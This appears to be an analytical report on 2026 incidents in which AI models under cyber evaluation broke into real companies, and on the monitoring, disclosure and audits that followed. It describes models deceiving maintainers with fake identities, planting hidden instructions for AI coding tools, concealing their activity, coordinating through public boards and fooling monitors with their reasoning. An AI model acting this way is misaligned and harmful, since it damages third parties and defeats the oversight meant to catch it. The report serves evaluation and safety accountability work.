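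Live monitoring is the best second barrier, provided that the monitor does not assume the model's account of events is true. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, though Anthropic designed them after it knew about the first three. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The same monitor detected the research model's problem only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. A monitor therefore needs to assess actions both with and without the model's reasoning. In an exercise that should have no internet access, an alarm on any outside connection is simpler and does not depend on the model's explanation.

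In October, Anthropic disclosed several other unintended actions in tests. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). This model was supposed to be using live websites. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. The police had marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

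According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Previously, at Irregular, models had open internet access for months before anyone monitored how they used it.

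## Incidents at Meta and Google

Meta and Google were also customers of Irregular, and models from both companies broke into real organisations through internet connections that should have been closed. Each company confirmed this only after journalists learned of it, and gave far less detail than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The public knows roughly what went wrong but very little about how either company responded.

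### What Meta confirmed

On 5 August 2026, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during a test. The model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Other companies' models had done much the same. The technology news site The Information broke the story, and most of the other details come from its unnamed sources. They identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its best for practical coding and agent work, and said that it had altered the victim's internal environment. Meta did not address this in its statement, though altering another company's systems is more serious than looking around in them.

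Meta promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*), but none appears to be public. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, said she was taken aback by how long the three developers had taken to detect the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring. Anthropic's own account supports her criticism. Whether it applies to Meta is impossible to tell, because the company did not say when the test took place or when it discovered the behaviour. Irregular later said it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. If Meta was among them, it may have learned of the break-in from Irregular, its supplier, about a week before the press reported it.

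Meta had also stated publicly that the model was within safe margins for cyber risk. If The Information's sources named the right model, a model with this rating broke into a company. The rating could still be correct, because Meta's framework is about catastrophic harm, and breaking into one company falls far short of that. But a model far below the catastrophic threshold can still be unsafe to leave connected to the internet with an instruction to attack something. The strongest measures in Meta's framework start only at its critical threshold, so Meta may have fully complied with it.

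In an earlier case at Meta, an agent that was helping staff gave advice that led to employees having unauthorised access to data for almost two hours. The agent was in effect a careless insider, and closing the internet connection would have made no difference, because it did the damage through people who already had rights in Meta's systems. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access to data, whether a colleague or a model suggested it, is a sensible control.

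### The Senate letter

On 7 August, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter with 18 questions about the incident. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked what the misconfiguration was, which internal standards governed the sandbox and whether staff had followed them. She requested a time-stamped account from the model's first anomalous action to the repairs, including when Meta told the affected organisations. She also asked what else the model could have reached, and whether that included critical infrastructure.

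In the letter, Blunt Rochester also asked who at Meta can approve a test with reduced refusals, whether the task was solvable, and how the safeguards on internal models differ from those on public ones. She asked whether Meta staff watched the evaluations live and, if not, why the automated systems failed to stop the model. She also asked whether Meta had told any federal agency, and what tests it runs for behaviour such as copying weights or resisting shutdown.

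These are good questions, and Anthropic's reports show that a developer can answer many of them in public. The complete transcripts requested are harder to publish because they could expose the victim's data or a working method of attack, but Meta could show them to Senate staff in confidence.

The letter describes the incidents as "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access", which is true of OpenAI's models in July but not of Meta's, which already had an internet connection. Its question about earlier incidents covers only unauthorised access to "the internet or to external systems", so Meta could answer truthfully without mentioning the agent whose advice exposed internal data.

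Blunt Rochester asked for a written reply by 7 September. No reply appears to be public, and a letter from a single senator does not legally oblige a company to answer. She also called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The White House was taking a milder approach that week and, according to Reuters, had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models.

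### Google's three cases

On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository where programmers share code and used them to enter other protected systems.

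In these incidents, someone had chosen a weak password, and someone else had left credentials where anyone could read them. Exploiting those mistakes required none of the rare skills that cyber evaluations test for. A developer that strengthens its test environments only after a model has shown it can find zero-days will be too late to prevent similar incidents.

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company because the company's name matched a fictional target's. Willison quotes an OpenAI post saying that a fictional target in an Irregular test matched a real domain, which OpenAI's model then exploited. Models from three developers therefore encountered a name that Irregular should have checked, possibly in the same exercise.

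Irregular told the Journal that the model was not supposed to have internet access. But an unnamed source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how these evaluations, which typically do have internet access, would run. This gives some support to Anthropic's early description of a "misunderstanding". Both accounts could be true if some customers had asked for a closed environment and others had not been clear about what they wanted. In either case Google, like Anthropic, could have checked for internet access before the test.

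Google says that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that it was inside a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. If so, it behaved considerably better than Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, and Google has not said how long it was inside.

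Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini reliably stops. A model that stopped only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model seldom backed off quickly. Google has not published any replays of Gemini's cases.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the incidents showed why developers need to train powerful models to act responsibly, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). That is reasonable, but the model's restraint mattered only because the network boundary had failed. Google's account of the repairs also gives little detail. Adkins said her team had worked with Irregular on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", but she did not name any change to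 Google's own checks on its suppliers.

### Google's decision not to disclose

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. In that time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all confirmed incidents in tests run by Irregular. Google said the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped when it discovered the mistake. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reported that Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays those who report them.

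The comparison with a bug bounty fails mainly because these three companies had not given permission. In a bug bounty, owners invite people to attack their systems under published rules. Google says it contacted the companies, so they may at least have learned about their weak password or exposed credentials, as they would have from a bounty report. It has not said when. Since Google heard about the break-ins only in late July, the companies had probably gone at least eight weeks without a warning from Google.

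The argument from lack of harm is stronger. No law clearly required Google to publish, and by the time it learned of the break-ins there was little left to warn people about. Anthropic described the same fault in detail on 30 July, and Irregular says the fault has since been fixed. A further announcement from Google would have given other developers little more useful information.

A safeguard can fail even when the model does no harm. Gemini got in and out of three companies' systems through the same kind of opening that let Claude Mythos 5 publish malicious software. If developers report only the cases that end badly, outsiders will not see how often safeguards fail and only luck or the model's behavior prevents damage. Google's silence was also misleading. Until 18 September it was, in Sabin's words, "one of the only AI labs" without a disclosed breach of this kind, and a customer comparing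 suppliers could easily have taken that as a sign of better security.

### What each disclosure lets an outsider judge

The table compares what the four developers had made public about their main incidents. It uses the August 2026 statement for Meta and the September statement for Google.

| | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic (four incidents) | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date found | 20 July; earlier warnings also listed | 23–24 July; the fourth in August | Not disclosed | Late July, from Irregular |
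| Cause | Step-by-step account | Open connection, with an analysis of the models' behaviour | Misconfiguration at Irregular, with no further detail | Open connection and, in at least one case, a matching name |
| Duration | Timed almost to the minute in places | 10 to 34 hours of active work in the first six runs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Victims told | Contacted Hugging Face on 20 July | Began contacting the first three on 27 July | Not disclosed | Yes, date not disclosed |
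| Controls changed | Long list, partly unfinished | Blocking monitors, stronger isolation, conditions for testers | Not disclosed | Changes at Irregular; none of Google's own |

Outsiders can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations against the companies' own evidence. OpenAI's timeline shows that staff let a run continue after an accurate warning, and Anthropic's replays undermine its first claim that the models had behaved more or less reasonably. Google's statement allows outsiders to judge only the cause and the company's decision to stay silent. Meta's statement doesn't even show whether the company has a working process for telling victims.

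The fuller disclosures have gaps too, some of which outsiders have found. In September the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. They called the attack undisclosed. Willison describes an earlier report by the same three and a colleague, Cormac Slade Byrd, on OpenAI agents that had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, sent heavy traffic and tried without success to exploit a public note-taking tool.

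Anthropic also left out facts that would have helped readers judge its disclosures. In October it described its agents' activity on several websites but did not name the sites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told The New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

### Why a short list of incidents is not a good record

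The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how hard it looked and what it chose to publish. Meta has disclosed one break-in in Irregular's tests, Google three and Anthropic four, so ranking them by this count would make Meta look safest. Suppose two developers each had ten incidents last year. One searches all its records, finds eight and publishes them. The other checks a small sample, finds one and publishes it. The second appears eight times safer, although it had just as many incidents and knows less about them.

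Anthropic's July review missed its fourth incident. If Anthropic had stopped searching after that review, its record would look better even though its security would be worse. Neither Meta nor Google described a comparable search of its own records when it confirmed its incidents.

Rating companies on the incidents they disclose would also give them a reason to stop looking for them. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that security was becoming more important to businesses choosing AI suppliers. Those businesses would do better to ask how a developer searches for incidents than how many it has announced.

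Treating silence as a sign of failure would be just as wrong. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no incident, perhaps because it uses a different testing company or runs its cyber evaluations on machines with no route to the internet. Or it may have had one and be waiting for a victim to repair a flaw, or have told a regulator in confidence. Google's seven weeks of silence did conceal three break-ins, but Irregular has never said how many customers the fault affected, so there is no way to estimate how many other quiet developers are in the same position.

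A developer that found no incidents could publish evidence of this without revealing much about its defences. It could report, as Anthropic did, how many transcripts it searched, how it chose which ones to examine closely and what it might have missed. Such a report would be evidence of safety, especially if an outside assessor had checked a sample.

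## The UK AI Security Institute's test with internet access allowed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their developers release them. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations used the internet to target strangers, as agents had done in Irregular's tests. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Irregular had left the connection open by mistake. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI's mistake was that it did not reconsider in time a decision about risk it had made for weaker models.

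### Two practice networks and an open connection

AISI measures cyber ability on ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. The July evaluation compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Each agent had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a flag.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines isolated from the rest of its infrastructure. It gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would also have that access. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block attacks in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these choices common practice in frontier evaluations.

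According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It gave no rules for using the internet. AISI intended the agents to stay within the range, but they had to infer this.

### What the agents did

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

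| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found an unrelated public open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the task and proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used fake identities to press them to approve the change. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

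People outside AISI stopped the attack. A maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for running suspect code. The agent briefly had access to that environment, so if the person had been less careful, it might have gained access to an ordinary computer. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

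Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, and it put attack code on a publicly accessible server, though the setup did not work. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all could reach the same public website, which served as a message board, as the package service had for OpenAI's agents. To keep runs separate, evaluators also have to restrict what agents can reach outside their sandboxes.

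### Reading the counts

The overall figure of 8 per cent depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. For Mythos 5 alone, the share was 21 per cent. If AISI had run the other five models more often, the overall figure might well have been lower without any model behaving better.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they should not be counted as 19 separate incidents. The runs were not independent either, because agents reused what others had left behind. Even if all 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, the results would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 35 per cent.

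AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly treated the challenge as impossible to solve without going out of scope. This probably raised the count, but the agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

A later experiment suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, nearly three times the share in which it had taken any unsanctioned action in July. Each simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model was stuck from the start. Neither figure measures how often a customer would see such behaviour in ordinary work with the filters on.

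### An alert on the fourth day

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had taken more than five hours to begin stopping its runs after the alert of 19 July.

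The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. A timeline of the most serious run covers 34.5 hours, so someone who checked on the agent only twice a day might have stopped the run partway.

AISI was also lucky that the alert came when it did. The agent switched to Tor, which looked suspicious, because GitHub, the site that hosts the project, had restricted what it could do. Its earlier activity had not stood out because AISI allowed ordinary traffic to GitHub. General security monitoring is designed to detect traffic that shouldn't be there, but on a range with open internet access, few destinations are clearly off limits. AISI was not running a monitor built for the evaluation, which could have applied the limits of the exercise and flagged a message to a real maintainer as out of scope.

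AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. This was faster than Google, which stayed silent for seven weeks, but a private warning in July would have been better because a developer can pass the warning on to its other testers. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their incidents. Outsiders can therefore judge how much the instructions contributed to the incident.

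### A risk accepted for weaker models

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It now says "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training which uses of the internet were allowed, or to tell them not to use social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

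Few organisations knew more than AISI about how quickly those capabilities were advancing. Earlier in 2026, it had reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. If the length doubles every four months, a decision about internet access made a year earlier would have been based on models that could complete tasks only an eighth as long.

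Two more recent warnings came on 21 July, when AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AISI started this evaluation four days later with internet access still allowed.

AISI could have postponed the runs without redesigning the test, and its comparison of two practice networks could probably have waited. In its defence, four days was little time for a redesign, and models that cheat usually do so without involving third parties. OpenAI's models had also defeated a barrier, so AISI could have taken their break-in as a warning about sandboxes rather than about deliberately giving models internet access.

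AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, which makes the omission harder to excuse. The cyber ranges were the tests in which AISI told models to attack something and turned off the filters. AISI's own guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the evaluation.

Organisations have to accept some risks, but each decision to accept one needs a person responsible for it and a set condition for reconsidering it. AISI was already measuring models' scores on its ranges, so it could have required a new decision whenever a model passed a certain score.

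### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Human attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may fail at tasks it could do for a criminal. A low score could lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, defended AISI in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

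Other observers were more critical. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Incident Report*, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing at all. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worried that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Her criticism is fair to the extent that AISI supplied both the goal and the means, but the goal was to attack a simulated network, and nobody asked the model to invent people to deceive a stranger.

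Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure in the summer's incidents was the lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. He is right that every such test needs monitoring, but monitoring alone doesn't make open internet access safe. Nobody can recall a message to a stranger after the monitor flags it, so the monitor would have to block actions before they happen.

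AISI could have prepared most of the tools in advance or allowed downloads only from a short list of sites. Either arrangement would have prevented fake accounts and messages to maintainers. OpenAI could have taken the same precautions for ExploitGym. Professional penetration testers also have internet access, but they work within an agreed scope.

Abilities that involve the outside world, such as deceiving people, are harder to test. An evaluator can avoid harming anyone by using another AI model to simulate the internet, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but the model being tested may detect the simulation. In 89 per cent of its runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described the results it was getting as fabricated, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. If later models become even better at detecting simulations, closed tests will become less informative. This is the best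 argument for some live internet access, but it justifies only supervised tests on people and companies that have agreed to take part.

### Changes and later findings

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. Each evaluation now needs a justification for internet access, which was previously the default for cyber tests.

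The developers can also set conditions, because AISI needs their permission to switch off their filters. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Irregular has called for urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped but would not have been enough. During long runs, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and in July these summaries misleadingly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues corrected the summary and resumed the run in a simulation. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even when they added 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real. When asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm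 a real person. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in the original task prompt might work better or worse than one in a summary.

Newer Claude models behaved much better in the 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose among OpenAI's models, from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra's suspicion that its surroundings were fake complicates the comparison. The later Claude models also recognised more often that they were being tested for alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

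An evaluator can decide how much internet access to give a model without settling that disagreement. On 23 October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI is sharing the July transcripts with METR for an independent review.

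## What outside assessors have been able to check

The transcripts from AISI will let METR compare the institute's account of its July test with the original records. Outsiders who assess an AI developer's security usually have much less evidence. Some score companies on the information they publish. Auditors inspect company records within limits the company sets, and a few researchers have worked inside the companies for days or weeks. No outsider appears to have published a test of the isolation, limits on outbound traffic and credentials on a cluster where a developer trains or evaluates its models.

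### Scores based on public documents

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

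OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On the commitment to weight security, the average was only 17 per cent. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about 8 of the 48 possible points.

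A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so it is closer to "not disclosed" than to "insecure". They point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and that some may withhold details of their defences for security reasons. Companies that largely do not develop models also lower the average, although the commitment makes little sense for them.

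These scores are not evidence of which company would be hardest to steal from, because they depend on what companies publish. A company with good security but no public description of it could go from zero to full marks by publishing a single page, while a year of undisclosed improvements might not raise a company's score at all. Disclosure still has some value, because employees and journalists can contradict a published claim.

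The 30 indicators also cover little about agents. None covers sandboxes or outbound connections, so OpenAI's high score was not evidence for or against the security of the environment its models escaped from in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall. The experts see the companies' answers to a questionnaire as well as public documents. But those answers are self-reported, and none of the index's six categories specifically covers the security of research networks.

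### Ordinary security audits

Companies that sell software to other businesses often pay auditors to check their security, and the two most common credentials are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires a certified company to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and keep checking and improving those controls.

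Either kind of audit could cover a research cluster, but the company decides which systems to include. Companies usually want an audit because their customers ask for one, so it tends to cover the products those customers buy. OpenAI, for example, has described its SOC 2 report as covering its business versions of ChatGPT and its API. Companies normally share the full SOC 2 report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. No developer appears to have published an audit result for a research cluster.

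Extending these audits to research clusters would help with ordinary weaknesses. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine that lacked a security update, and for months many jobs had shared one credential. Auditors routinely look for missing updates and shared credentials.

An audit might have been less useful for finding OpenAI's main design error, which was to connect the package service to both the agents and the internet. Auditors mostly test whether a company's controls work as the company describes them. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection, so a control described that way would have passed. Finding the error required checking which other systems the containers could reach and what those systems could connect to. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, routinely check this.

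Auditors also rely on samples. If one in every hundred decisions to grant access broke the rules, a sample of 25 would have only a 22 per cent chance of including a bad one. That may be enough to judge whether a company generally follows its procedures, but an agent that tries every route could exploit a single bad decision that the sample missed.

### METR's assessment of four developers

A few assessors have seen material that the companies do not publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It focused mainly on rogue deployment, in which agents run on a company's computers outside its control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

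METR assessed what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and one for what it had done to avoid detection. Its examples of going beyond the user's intent included breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet. METR was already classifying this behaviour before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

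Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the assessment found weaknesses in the monitoring that agents could exploit. It also reports that agents did not yet have the judgement or reliability to keep a rogue deployment going if the company investigated seriously. METR warned that agents' means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase" within months, and that AI monitors might collude with the agents they were watching.

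This was a good forecast. In July, OpenAI's agents kept operating through several weeks of partial warnings, but within about a day of starting a proper investigation, OpenAI discovered that they had taken over the package service. The warning about the coming months was also right.

The report also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. It covered the four weeks up to 16 March. On 12 May, a week before METR published it, OpenAI's agents began using a message board to leave each other messages.

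METR has also tested two developers' internal monitoring. At Anthropic in March, METR (2026) found gaps, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Rein and Kaufman found gaps at OpenAI too. OpenAI says it has fixed every gap that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not checked this. Constantin reports that the monitor they tested did not cover reinforcement learning runs at first, whereas OpenAI says it was monitoring many of its frontier runs.

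### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed independent account of any incident in 2026 comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI originally planned two days of visits. For these, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the first set, but this selection was better because it depended much less on what OpenAI already thought was important. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files.

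METR then tested how complete the evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. It estimated that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity. The investigators could check OpenAI's selection because they had the raw messages.

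To read all the transcripts, each of the three people would have had to get through about 72 a day, every day, and many ran to millions of tokens. So they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes, some of which it didn't notice for some time. A second set of agents based on another company's model would have been a useful check.

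METR could not question the internal model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers as well. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for more data. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents took control of the cluster that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

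The inquiry still added a great deal, because outsiders without access to the agents' reasoning would have had little basis for challenging OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for solutions.

However, the inquiry had the wrong scope for judging OpenAI's security. It covered seven agreed questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The review period ended on 13 July, so the inquiry also left out the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its controls failed and whether the new ones work.

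OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

METR also disclosed that, while drafting, it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. But a company can influence a report without editing it if the assessors hope to be invited back.

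### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering material for this investigation. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, it had much less access. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the report that Anthropic had published in August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's own report can judge whether its argument follows from the evidence presented, but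 not whether the report leaves anything out.

METR had taken on that review before Anthropic offered better terms. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

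*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

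METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but readers must take much of its reasoning on trust. A study of Anthropic's security could easily be redacted as heavily, because the most informative evidence would often be the most useful to an attacker.

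### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. In their January 2026 paper, they define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company.
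- **AAL-3** takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines its systems and internal processes more fully.
- **AAL-4** is strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they provide. It recommends that all frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

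The paper came out before most of the assessments in the table, so the levels shown are estimates based on these short definitions.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Documents the companies had published | Below AAL-1 |
| AI Safety Index | Public material and questionnaires | Below AAL-1 |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Company records, within a scope the company sets | Not comparable; mostly about ordinary IT security |
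| METR's assessment of four developers | Non-public information from each company | AAL-1, with the company-wide view of AAL-2 |
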